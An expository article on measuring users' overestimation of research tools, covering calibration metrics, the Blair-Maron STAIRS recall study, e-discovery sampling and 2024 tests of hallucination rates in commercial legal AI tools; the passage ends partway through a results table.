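# Measuring how far users overestimate the reliability of AI research assistants

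## What it means to overestimate a research tool

An AI research assistant answers research questions in prose, usually citing documents it has searched. Lawyers use such tools to find case law, and scholars use similar ones to search scientific papers. A person overestimates a tool when they believe its answers are right, or complete, more often than they are. The problem is older than language models. In 1985, researchers compared how much of the relevant material lawyers thought they had found in a litigation database with how much they had actually found.

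Overestimation matters most when a user is deciding whether to check an answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from tests of legal research tools. Lexis+ AI, a commercial tool, produced a fluent passage on whether Missouri may punish people for sleeping on public land. The passage named a section of a new statute, mentioned the governor who signed it, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The statute and the case were both real, but the passage left out that the Missouri Supreme Court struck the statute down in *Byrd*. According to the paper, a lawyer who receives such answers can either verify every proposition and citation by hand, which takes up the time the tool should save, or take the risk and perhaps neglect a professional duty. The passage would read just as smoothly if the statute had survived, so the choice depends largely on what the lawyer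 already believes about the tool.

### From search results to written answers

A retrieval system returns documents in response to a query and leaves the reading to the user. A web search engine is one, and so is a legal database that takes keywords joined by AND and OR. Such a system can go wrong by returning documents that are beside the point or by missing documents that matter, and there is a standard measure for each failure. Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto, in *Retrieval Evaluation*, write R for the set of all relevant documents and A for the set that the search returned. Then:

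recall = |R ∩ A| / |R|

precision = |R ∩ A| / |A|

Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the search found, and precision is the share of the found documents that are relevant. Suppose a collection holds 200 relevant documents, and a search returns 50 documents, of which 40 are relevant. Precision is 40/50, or 80%, and recall is 40/200, or 20%. A lawyer who reads all 50 sees that four in five are useful and may well conclude that the search went well, because reading them doesn't reveal that the search missed 160 other relevant documents.

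Recall and precision trade off against each other. A search that returns the whole collection has perfect recall and almost no precision. Someone looking for a restaurant wants only a few good results, while a lawyer preparing for trial may need nearly every relevant document and will accept some irrelevant ones to get them.

An AI research assistant reads documents as well as searching for them, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software converts the user's question into a form that it can compare with documents, often an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing the meaning of a text. It then selects the documents in the collection that match best and puts text from them in a language model's prompt, along with the original question. The model uses both to write an answer. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam. If a user asks for the year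 of *Brown v. Board of Education*, a RAG tool looks up the case and gives the record to the model, which would otherwise have to produce a date from what it learned in training.

This helps but does not guarantee a correct answer, because each step can fail and the failures can compound. The same researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The search turned up a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the plaintiff's surname and the word "judge" resembled the query. The model then presented the case as one of Wilgarten's notable opinions, although a different judge wrote it and hardly anyone has cited it since. A user who clicked the citation would have reached a real court document. The researchers therefore count a statement as a hallucination if it is false or if its cited source does not support it.

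When a research tool returns a list, the user compares each document with the question, but when it writes an answer, the user judges a summary of documents they have not read. The legal tools in this test showed which documents they had retrieved, so a careful lawyer could check them. Studies of "trust in AI" often don't distinguish between whether people check the sources and whether they believe the answer.

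### Belief, trust and reliance

"Overestimating a research tool" can refer to four different things. The first is belief about the tool, an estimate of how often it is right over many questions. The second is belief about one answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) calls this human confidence and defines it as the probability a person gives to an answer being correct, judging only by the model's language. The third is general trust, an attitude towards a tool or towards AI as a whole. The fourth is reliance, which is what people do with the answer.

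A good track record is a sensible reason to trust a tool, but it does not show which answers are wrong, so users should sometimes doubt an answer from a tool they trust. A lawyer can reasonably think that a tool is right nine times in ten and still doubt its answer about an obscure tax deadline. An experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that people are not very good at making this distinction. Participants interacted with assistants that had different track records, and each assistant then argued for an answer that the researchers had assigned to it. Assistants with a helpful or a mixed record could move people towards false answers, and the researchers found no evidence that the assistants were more persuasive when the assigned answer was true.

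General trust is even further from an estimate of accuracy. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and reliance as observable behaviour. Someone may distrust a tool but use it to meet a deadline, or trust it and still check every line. Questionnaires usually measure trust by agreement with statements on a scale of, say, one to seven, and a score of five does not translate into any particular percentage of right answers.

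Overreliance is acting on a tool's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting an answer when it is right. Counting how often people agree with a tool does not distinguish either from sensible use, or show whether the tool influenced them, since they may already have held the same view. In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, people therefore answered first, then saw the AI's advice, and could then revise their answer. This lets researchers measure how often people who began with a wrong answer switched to correct advice, and how often people who began with the right answer kept it despite wrong advice.

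Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, measured several of these things in one experiment, which makes it easy to see how much they differ. Each of 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. After each question, participants rated how hard they thought it was for the chatbot, which gives a rough measure of their belief about that one answer. At the end, they filled in a scale of general trust in chatbots. The researchers recorded whether each final answer matched the chatbot's, and a browser extension logged which web pages participants opened.

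Participants who generally trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out across all the questions, so a study that compared only trust and average accuracy would have found no relationship. Similarly, participants who thought a particular question was too hard for the chatbot did better when it was wrong, but they also rejected correct answers.

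Checking followed a different pattern again. Eighty-two participants opened non-AI sources for all six questions and 63 for none. People with more trust in chatbots opened such sources less often, but whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference, so checking seemed to depend more on the person than on the answer. These were paid online participants answering factual questions for ten pence each on top of an hourly rate, and a lawyer who could lose a client or a licence might behave differently. Still, the result is a reason for caution about inferring belief from behaviour, because a participant who checked nothing may have been certain the chatbot was right or may just have wanted to finish.

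### Subtracting accuracy from belief

With belief about answers expressed as a probability, overestimation becomes a simple subtraction:

overestimation = mean stated confidence − share of correct answers

Estimated and actual reliability must refer to the same tool and the same answers. Subtracting actual from estimated reliability gives a positive result if people think the tool is better than it is, and a negative result if they think it is worse. If users of a retrieval system estimate their recall, the overestimate is the recall they believe they reached minus the recall they did reach.

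An AI research assistant gives ten answers, and seven are right. One user rates each answer 90% likely to be correct. Their mean confidence is 90% and the tool's accuracy is 70%, so they overestimate it by 20 percentage points. Another user gives a rating of 90% to each of the seven right answers and 40% to each of the three wrong ones. Their mean confidence is (7 × 90 + 3 × 40) / 10, or 75%, so they overestimate the tool by 5 points.

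The second user is better off because their ratings show which answers to check, not because their gap is smaller. Suppose both users have time to check three answers. The second user checks the three they rated at 40% and catches every error. The first user has no basis for choosing. Three answers picked at random will contain 0.9 errors on average, and this user would have to check all ten to be sure of catching every error. Someone who rates every answer at 70% does not overestimate the tool at all, but has no better basis for choosing than the first user. An accurate opinion of the tool can help a person decide how much checking the work needs overall, but not which answers to check first.

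Two further measures make the difference precise. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right at that confidence: among all the answers that a well-calibrated person rates at 70%, about 70% are correct. The common summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

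ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Here N is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, and conf(Bₘ) and acc(Bₘ) are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. The user who always says 90% has one occupied bin and an ECE of 20 points. The user who says 90% or 40% has two occupied bins. In the upper bin all seven answers are right, so 90% is too low by 10 points. In the lower bin all three are wrong, so 40% is too high by 40 points. The ECE is the weighted average, 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 points.

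The two users therefore have almost the same ECE, although their overestimation differs by a factor of four. Overestimation is signed, so excess doubt about the right answers offsets excess belief in the wrong ones (12 − 7 = 5), while ECE adds the sizes of the errors. Steyvers and colleagues point out that an ECE above zero may therefore mix overconfidence with underconfidence. ECE also needs plenty of data. Each of their participants judged 40 answers, but individual bins were still too sparse, so the researchers had to compute ECE for whole groups.

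Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which has a simple reading despite its name. Pair every right answer with every wrong answer and find the share of pairs in which the right one got the higher confidence:

AUC = (1 / (N₊ × N₋)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ I(Cᵢ > Cⱼ)

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the user's confidence in a right answer and a wrong one, and I equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. By the usual convention, a tie counts as one half. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The user who gives 90% to the right answers and 40% to the wrong ones orders all 21 pairs correctly and scores 1. A user who gives every answer the same confidence ties on all 21 and scores 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

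| Stated confidence | Overestimation | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 20 points | 20 points | 0.5 |
| 90% for right answers, 40% for wrong ones | 5 points | 19 points | 1.0 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 points | 0 points | 0.5 |

Only AUC measures whether a user knows which answers to check. When Steyvers and colleagues showed people ordinary explanations from three language models, the average AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60. The models have since been superseded, but the result suggests that people do slightly better than a user who says 90% every time (an AUC of 0.5) and much worse than one who can always tell right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 1).

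### What the user cannot see

The discussion so far has treated answers as either right or wrong, but many are correct and still leave out something that matters, which is the written counterpart of low recall. A reader who suspects that a sentence is false can look it up, but a reader who doesn't already know about a missing exception to a rule has no particular reason to search for it.

In interviews for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten experts raised some form of incompleteness without prompting when they judged answers to scholarly questions. According to the paper, a subtle omission can do as much harm as a major one because the answer still looks informative enough.

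The clearest measurements of how hard it is to spot omissions come from AI reviewers. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made flawed copies of clinical notes, some with a fact removed and some with a fact added or altered. They then measured how often an AI judge with access to the consultation transcript scored the flawed copy below the clean one. Across eight designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones, where 0.5 is chance. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in models reviewing answer keys, which caught 71–86% of the items that researchers had wrongly added and 10–15% of those that researchers had removed.

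People may not share this weakness to the same degree. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as other mistakes. Physicians, however, have a good idea of what a clinical note should contain. Similar knowledge helped the AI judges, which did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A lawyer who consults a research tool because they do not know the law has no such list, so an omission is probably harder for them to spot than a false sentence, although the experiments with physicians and AI judges do not test this directly.

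Omissions also complicate the measurement of accuracy. Graders compare the tool's answers with reference answers that experts or documents have fixed in advance, and they must decide how to score incomplete answers. Magesh and colleagues marked an answer as correct if its content was true and relevant, even if it did not fully address the question. That rule is reasonable for a study of false statements. But if a lawyer takes "correct" to include "complete", subtracting accuracy under this rule from the lawyer's confidence will understate how much the lawyer overestimates the tool.

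A study of overestimation therefore needs to measure both belief and accuracy, for the same answers and in the same units. Many studies measure only one. Magesh and colleagues marked the answers to 202 legal queries by hand but did not ask lawyers how reliable they thought those answers were. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) asked respondents to rate the AI answers they had encountered in the past. They rated them as moderately accurate (a mean of 3.39 on the rating scale), but nobody had marked those answers, and a scale rating is not a percentage. Yazan and colleagues knew which of the chatbot's answers were wrong, but they asked how hard each question was for the chatbot, not how likely its answer was to be right, so their data show overreliance but do not give a figure for overestimation.

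## Lawyers searching a litigation database in the late 1970s

In the late 1970s, a company defending itself against a large lawsuit put its evidence into a computer database, and two researchers tested how well its lawyers could search it. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each question, and they kept searching until they were satisfied. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, estimated that the lawyers had found about 20% of the relevant documents.

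The 20% came from six months of sampling and rating documents, while the 75% was a target the lawyers had set for themselves. Later writers have nonetheless cited the difference as evidence that lawyers greatly overestimate how well their searches work.

### The test

The software was IBM's STAIRS (Storage and Information Retrieval System), which could find any word in the stored text. Users could search for documents that contained several words, or that contained them in the same sentence or next to each other. This meant the company didn't have to pay people to read each document and label it by subject.

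The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages on paper. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) later identified the case as a $237 million dispute between the City of San Francisco and the contractors building the Bay Area's BART railway. *Full Text Retrieval* (Blair, 1986) reports that editors usually entered only the passages they considered most significant, so the database was not quite full text, and a search could not match a word that appeared only in the rest of a document.

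The participants were the two principal defence lawyers and two paralegals who knew the case and had experience with STAIRS. The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. For each one, a paralegal searched the database and sent the lawyer photocopies of the results. The lawyer marked every document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and then either asked for more searching or stopped. The lawyer and paralegal could discuss the request as often as they liked, and they revised many searches ten or more times.

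A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied with it. The researchers then measured precision and recall for 40 of the requests, and used the other 11 to check their sampling and look for bias in the ratings.

### Estimating what a search missed

Precision was easy to calculate because the lawyers had rated every document they received. Recall also depends on the relevant documents that a search missed, and nobody could read all 40,000 documents for each request. A random sample of the whole collection would not have helped much either, because so few documents were relevant. In the 1996 article, Blair puts the number at 100 to 200 for most requests, or 0.25–0.5% of the collection. The researchers drew one such sample as a control, and it contained no relevant documents that the searches had missed.

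They therefore looked where missed documents were most likely to be. Suppose a paralegal searches for documents containing all four words "brake", "failure", "test" and "report". The search misses any document that has the first three words but not "report", although it may well be relevant. The researchers took the searchers' queries and reversed one or more conditions, for example by searching for "brake", "failure" and "test" without "report". A query with four terms gives 14 subsets of this kind, which do not overlap with each other or with the original results. The researchers also widened the queries with synonyms.

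They then drew random samples from these subsets and sent each sample to the lawyer who had made the request. The lawyers did not know that these documents came from outside their own results, so they could not make a search look better by marking the documents it had missed as irrelevant. Their ratings were also stable. When the researchers sent them the same sets again, sometimes months later, the lawyers rated a few documents a category lower but did not switch any between relevant and irrelevant.

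An invented example shows how the estimate works. A search returns 40 documents, and the lawyer judges 30 of them relevant. The researchers build two subsets from the documents that the search did not return. One holds 400 documents, and the lawyer marks 20 out of a random 100 as relevant, which suggests about 80 in the whole subset. The other holds 1,000 documents, and a sample of 100 contains 4 relevant ones, which suggests about 40. Then:

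estimated maximum recall = 30 / (30 + 80 + 40) = 20%

This calculation assumes that none of the remaining 38,560 documents are relevant. If 50 of them are, recall is 30/200, or 15%. A random sample of 500 of the remaining documents would, more often than not, include none of those 50.

Any relevant documents missed outside the subsets would lower recall, so the study's figures are upper limits. Blair and Maron thought they might have found fewer than half of the relevant documents that the searches missed. But the limits are estimates and depend on which documents happened to be sampled. If the first sample in the example had contained 15 relevant documents instead of 20, the result would have been 30/130, or 23%.

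### What the searches found

Across the 40 requests, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. Precision ranged from 19.6% to 100%, and recall from 2.8% to 78.7%. A few good searches raised the average recall, but half of the requests had a recall of about 14% or less. Only one exceeded the lawyers' target of 75%, and the next best reached 50%.

For nine requests, every document the search returned was relevant. A lawyer reading those results would have seen nothing wrong with them, but none of the nine searches found more than 19% of the relevant documents, and one found only 2.8%, the lowest recall in the study.

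Missing a marginally relevant document may not matter much, so in the 1986 article Blair recalculated the results with stricter definitions of relevance. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Documents counted as relevant | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Vital, satisfactory and marginally relevant | 20.0% ± 4.9 | 79.0% |
| Vital and satisfactory | 25.3% ± 6.6 | 56.6% |
| Vital only | 48.2% ± 14.8 | 18.2% |

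The searches were better at finding the vital documents, but they still missed about half of them, and the lawyers had said they needed them all. The average recall of 48.2% for vital documents leaves out 13 requests for which neither the searches nor the samples contained any. If each of those requests had at least one vital document somewhere in the collection, the average falls to 32.6%.

The researchers tested whether a lawyer might do better than the paralegals, since a lawyer at the terminal could judge each result immediately and adjust the query. They picked five completed requests at random and had the lawyer search again in person. The lawyer did better on three and worse on two. Mean recall rose from 10.7% to 15.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Five requests are too few to rule out a real advantage for lawyers, but the lawyer's best result was 26.4%, still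 far below the target.

### Why recall was so low

To find a document by its words, a searcher has to guess which words its author used. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" together with relevant names. When the researchers looked for missed documents, they found that people had also called it an "event", an "incident", a "situation", a "problem" or a "difficulty". Critics of what had happened tended to write "accident", while those who might be to blame preferred something like "unfortunate situation". The minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. Other relevant documents were written before the accident, so they could not mention it.

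Technical terms were no more predictable. One request concerned "trap correction", which other documents called "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system". The system's inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and people who tested it in another city called it the "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours at the terminal tracing these names and stopped because they ran out of time. For another request, the searchers used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more words and phrases that led to relevant documents.

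Searching for more words one at a time was often impractical because common terms returned too much. Some single words matched over 10,000 documents. Searchers dealt with this by requiring additional words, but each requirement also excluded relevant documents. Blair and Maron illustrate the effect with made-up probabilities. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the searcher thinks of a certain word and a 0.7 chance that a relevant document contains it. The chance of finding the document with that word is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. For a second word, the chances are 0.5 and 0.6, which gives 0.30. If the query requires both words, all four conditions have to hold:

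0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126

If a query requires five words and each step has a probability of 0.7, the result is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If each probability is 0.5, the result is about one in a thousand. Queries with four or five required terms were not unusual in the test.

The calculation assumes that the words occur independently. A document that contains one word about a subject is more likely to contain another, so in practice recall probably falls less steeply. The searchers also combined the results of many queries, which helps explain why they reached 20% overall when a single five-word query might find 3% or less.

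A later experiment, reported in Sormunen's *A Method for Measuring Wide Range Performance of Boolean Queries* (2000), supports the general explanation. A computer worked out the best possible queries for a collection whose relevant documents were already known. The hardest documents to retrieve were those that only implied an important concept. The experiment also supported Blair and Maron's hypothesis that recall falls as full-text databases grow.

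### Why the lawyers did not notice

The lawyers had worked on the case from the beginning. According to the 1996 article, they and the paralegals had chosen the documents for the database over a year. They might therefore have been expected to notice when a search missed some, and Blair writes that a lawyer would sometimes remember more relevant documents than the search had found. The lawyer would then continue searching, but always finished believing that the search had found at least 75% of the relevant documents.

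Blair and Maron explain this by the difference between recognising a document and recalling it. The lawyers were very consistent when they judged a document in front of them, but they could not list from memory everything relevant in 350,000 pages. They remembered the gist of what they had read but not the wording, which they needed for a search. They could not tell from the results what was missing. The information scientist Don Swanson had described the same problem in 1960 as the "fallacy of abundance". A library search usually turns up plenty of material, so it is easy to assume that it has missed little.

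One possible explanation is that the lawyers mistook precision for recall. They could see that about four in five of the documents they received were relevant, which is close to the 75% recall they wanted. To test this, the researchers looked at requests for which a lawyer accepted the first set of results. Average precision was 85.4% for these requests and 79.0% for all requests, but the difference was not statistically significant.

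This test was probably too weak to settle the question, because it compared the accepted requests with an average that included them. The requests that needed substantial revision, about 30% of the total, had an average precision of 62.1%, 23 points below the accepted requests. If these two groups make up the 40 requests, a rough calculation from the overall spread of the results puts the difference at nearly three standard errors, which would normally count as significant. Even so, it would not prove that low precision led the lawyers to ask for more, because the researchers calculated precision over everything a request eventually returned, and extra searching tends to bring in irrelevant documents.

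The 1986 article has more direct evidence on whether the lawyers mistook precision for recall. If they had simply been doing that, they would have stopped whenever precision was above 75%. But in several cases they asked for more searching when the precision of the first results was already above that level, including one case where it was 100%. In other cases, precision fell sharply as the search went on, yet the lawyer was eventually satisfied. Blair concluded that the explanation must be more complicated than a confusion of the two measures. High precision may still have reassured the lawyers, but they did not use it as their rule for stopping.

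### What the lawyers believed

The study appears to provide the figures needed to calculate overestimation. The lawyers believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents but had found at most about 20%, so they overestimated their recall by at least 55 percentage points.

The lawyers' written statements are hard to interpret. Blair and Maron report that a lawyer declared satisfaction with a search, and they explain in brackets that this meant more than 75% had been found. According to the 1996 article, however, the researchers told the lawyers to search until they had enough useful documents to conduct the defence, and the lawyers themselves volunteered 75% as the amount they needed. The figure was therefore a stopping rule for every request. The articles do not report that anyone asked the lawyers, at the end of a search, what percentage they thought they had found.

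A lawyer with 30 good documents on an issue might reasonably stop because they were enough to argue the point, without any opinion about whether they were three-quarters of those that existed. The lawyers also had practical reasons to stop. For most of the test, they received hundreds of documents a day to rate, on top of their work on other cases. The lawsuit had also just been settled, so missing a document could no longer lose them the case.

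Other evidence suggests that the lawyers really thought their searches were fairly complete. Blair and Maron report that the results astonished them, which would be odd if they had stopped searching because they were tired and suspected that much was missing. IBM also brought potential customers to see this installation and had the same lawyers and paralegals demonstrate it. The company claimed that STAIRS had achieved 80–90% recall in internal tests, although Blair does not say whether the lawyers had heard this.

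The lawyers therefore probably overestimated their recall by a large amount, but the 55-point figure is a reconstruction, not a measured average. The beliefs also came from only two people. Because the same threshold applied to every search, we cannot tell from the study whether the lawyers had any sense of which searches had gone badly. They may have been nearly certain about the search that found 78.7% and doubtful about the one that found 2.8%, but their written statements would not reflect this.

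### Salton's objections

The most prominent critic was Gerard Salton, a computer scientist who had run some of the early tests that favoured automatic text searching. In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986), he accepted the figures but thought they showed a good system, because a search with 75–80% precision usually has low recall.

Salton compared STAIRS with Medlars, a medical search service in which experts indexed every article by hand. When Medlars users searched narrowly, precision was 80% and recall was 19%, almost the same as in the STAIRS test. When they searched broadly, recall rose to 89% and precision fell to 20%. Users then had to look through 500 to 600 results from a collection of over 700,000 articles, far fewer results than Blair and Maron had predicted for large databases. In a NASA test with 44,000 documents, about as many as in the STAIRS test, computer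 searches of titles and abstracts had an average recall of 78% and a precision of 63%. Salton concluded that the size of a collection mattered less than its subject and the type of question.

Salton also objected that Blair and Maron had recommended manual indexing without testing it and had not compared large collections with small ones.

The two authors' point-by-point reply circulated among researchers for several years before it was published in 1990. In the 1996 article, Blair gave a reason to be wary of comparing recall between studies, without repeating that debate. The more thoroughly evaluators look for missed documents, the lower the recall they report, so a careless evaluation makes a system look better. A similar complaint about the Medlars test had appeared in the earlier article, which cited Swanson's argument that the test's method of estimating recall was biased. If Swanson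 was right, Salton was comparing an upper limit that had taken months of work with figures that may have been much too high.

The objection about manual indexing is stronger. Blair acknowledged that the study had not measured manual indexing, and said only that it was unlikely to have done much worse than 20%. By 1996, Blair also accepted that full-text search was arguably better than nothing, because most documents were by then created as computer files. Typing the study's documents into STAIRS had cost $26 each, or more than a million dollars in total.

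On the other hand, Blair argued that 20% was close to the best that STAIRS could do. The searchers knew the documents, and they did no better in the second half of the test than in the first, so lack of practice was probably not holding them back. An engineer had spent 18 months building a thesaurus for the system, but it led to no relevant documents that ordinary searching had missed. It linked engineering terms, but the lawyers needed different ways of talking about legal issues.

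In his article, Salton does not dispute what the lawyers believed, and he even says that many lawyers need high recall. If recall of about 20% was normal for this kind of search, as he argued, the lawyers expected far more than such searches usually delivered, and users of other systems may well have made the same mistake.

### Checking discarded documents in electronic discovery

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. When the documents are emails or other computer files, lawyers call it electronic discovery. *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010) describes a case against the tobacco industry in which the US government searched 18 million White House emails and retrieved 200,000 that might be relevant. Twenty-five people then spent six months reading them.

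A lawyer who overestimates how complete a discovery search is can harm the other side, which is entitled to the documents but does not know what the collection contains. Lawyers must certify that they have responded completely and in good faith, although courts do not expect a perfect search. Oard and colleagues report that many lawyers still chose keywords on their own and made little use of more advanced methods.

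One safeguard derives directly from the STAIRS method. After a search, the legal team draws a random sample from the documents it plans to discard, and reviewers count the relevant ones. This gives an estimate of the elusion rate, which is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Multiplying that rate by the number of discarded documents estimates how many relevant documents the search missed. Because the team samples from everything it discarded, it can estimate recall itself and not just an upper limit.

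A low elusion rate can be misleading, however. Suppose a team searches a million documents, finds 10,000 relevant ones and discards 980,000. In a random sample of 2,000 discarded documents, reviewers find 10 that are relevant. The elusion rate is 0.5%, which sounds excellent, but it implies about 4,900 missed documents:

recall = 10,000 / (10,000 + 4,900) ≈ 67%

If the team had found only 1,000 relevant documents with the same elusion rate, recall would have been 1,000/5,900, or 17%. A lawyer who hears that 99.5% of the discarded documents were irrelevant could easily believe both searches had gone well.

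The sample also has to be large. If 10 of 2,000 sampled documents are relevant, the true elusion rate could be anywhere from about 0.24% to 0.92%, so recall in the first case could be anywhere from 53% to 81%. Blair and Maron avoided this problem by sampling where relevant documents were concentrated, but this meant they didn't count relevant documents elsewhere.

Sampling of this kind gives lawyers a figure to use in place of their own impression, but measuring overestimation would also require asking them for an estimate before showing them the result. Researchers have put more effort into measuring the searches than into collecting such estimates. For the Legal Track, a series of tests within the US-based Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), assessors judged about 30,000 documents drawn from a collection of 7 million. Oard and colleagues state that lawyers greatly overestimate their recall,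 but the study they describe in support is still the one from 1985. Later experiments asked clinicians how confident they were in their answers to medical questions after a search, not what share of the relevant documents they thought they had found.

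## Error rates of commercial legal research tools in 2024

Between March and May 2024, Magesh and colleagues from Stanford and Yale put 202 legal questions to three AI research assistants sold to American lawyers. They found that 17% of the responses from two of the tools, and 33% from the third, contained a false statement or a citation that did not support its claim. The companies had told lawyers that the tools avoided such errors, or that their citations were free of them.

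The researchers checked the tools against those promises but did not ask lawyers what they believed, so the study measures the tools' accuracy but not how far users overestimate it.

### What the companies promised

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long shared most of the American legal research market. Both released AI research assistants in late 2023. LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI on 25 October, promising "hallucination-free linked legal citations" (LexisNexis, 2023). *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, a later company blog post by Wellen, described the citations as "100% hallucination-free". Thomson Reuters wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content and building in checks. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts".

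Some of these promises were narrower than they sound. The LexisNexis press release for the launch used "hallucinations" to mean invented content, and Wellen warned that no generative AI tool could be 100% accurate. In February 2024, Mike Dahn, head of product management for Westlaw, said on a podcast that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". He went on to explain that the company did not often see a made-up case or statute, according to the fuller passage that the podcast's host printed in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024).

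A citation can link to a real case and still mislead. Lexis+ AI attributed a real case to the fictional Judge Wilgarten, but the link was "hallucination-free" in LexisNexis's sense because the case exists. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would meet the same standard.

In another example, from a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard as the current rule for judging abortion restrictions. That standard came from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that describes *Casey* and that no court had overturned. Shepard's, the LexisNexis service for checking whether a case is still good law, showed a positive symbol beside it. A careful lawyer could have confirmed that *Reynolds* existed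 and was still in force, and still accepted the wrong rule.

LexisNexis has since reworded its blog post. The newer version, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024), calls the citations "verified and reliable" and says the software confirms that the cases it cites are real. The company's definition of a hallucination has changed less. *No Surprises* (Wellen, 2025) describes one as a citation, case or fact that an AI system has fabricated.

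### The questions

The researchers wanted questions that lawyers might really have to research, including some that would be hard for a tool that matches documents by similarity. They sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four factors in deciding fair use? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Can a private party in the Eighth Circuit sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act? |
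| False premise | 22 | Find a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from a solar panel by walking past it |
| Factual recall | 30 | In what year did the court decide *Riley v. Albany Savings Bank*? |

Twenty of the queries came word for word from LegalBench, a public set of legal test questions, and another 20 from practice questions for the bar exam. The team wrote or adapted the other 162. They registered all the queries on 22 March 2024, before running them, so that they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. They later made small corrections to some queries, but leaving out the corrected queries lowers the legal tools' hallucination rates by only one or two percentage points.

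The three commercial tools were Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The last two are Thomson Reuters products. The researchers pasted each query into a new conversation. For comparison, they put the queries to GPT-4, a general-purpose language model with no legal database to search, and instructed it to answer precisely, cite case law and avoid hedging.

### How the researchers marked the answers

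The marker first decided whether each response was correct, incorrect or a refusal, then checked the sources of the correct ones. A correct response was grounded if the documents it cited supported its main claims, misgrounded if they did not, and ungrounded if a main claim had no citation.

The paper illustrates the scheme with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. It does, under *Obergefell v. Hodges*. *Miranda v. Arizona* is about police questioning.

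| Response | Marks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct, grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda* | Correct, misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct, ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Incomplete |

Incorrect and misgrounded responses both count as hallucinations. The researchers treated an answer without citations more leniently than one with a bad citation because only the latter makes a false claim about a source.

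The marking was lenient about omissions, but a single false statement, even one irrelevant to the question, made the whole response count as incorrect. The hallucination rates may therefore include some answers that would not have harmed a lawyer.

Legal answers often call for judgment, so the researchers tested whether someone else would mark them the same way. Three people had shared the original marking. A fourth, working only from the written instructions, marked 48 of the responses again and reached the same result for 41 of them, or 85.4%. Some agreement would occur by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa adjusts for that:

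kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers report a kappa of 0.77, which is good for this kind of work. It implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37% of the responses: (0.854 − 0.365) / (1 − 0.365) = 0.77. Different markers might still have changed each tool's rates by a few percentage points, but probably not by enough to explain the difference between 17% and 33%.

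### What they found

The percentages below come from the counts in the paper's appendix. The last column excludes incomplete responses to show how often a tool went wrong when it gave a direct answer. This rate is approximate because incomplete responses include correct answers without citations as well as refusals.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, direct answers only |
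|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
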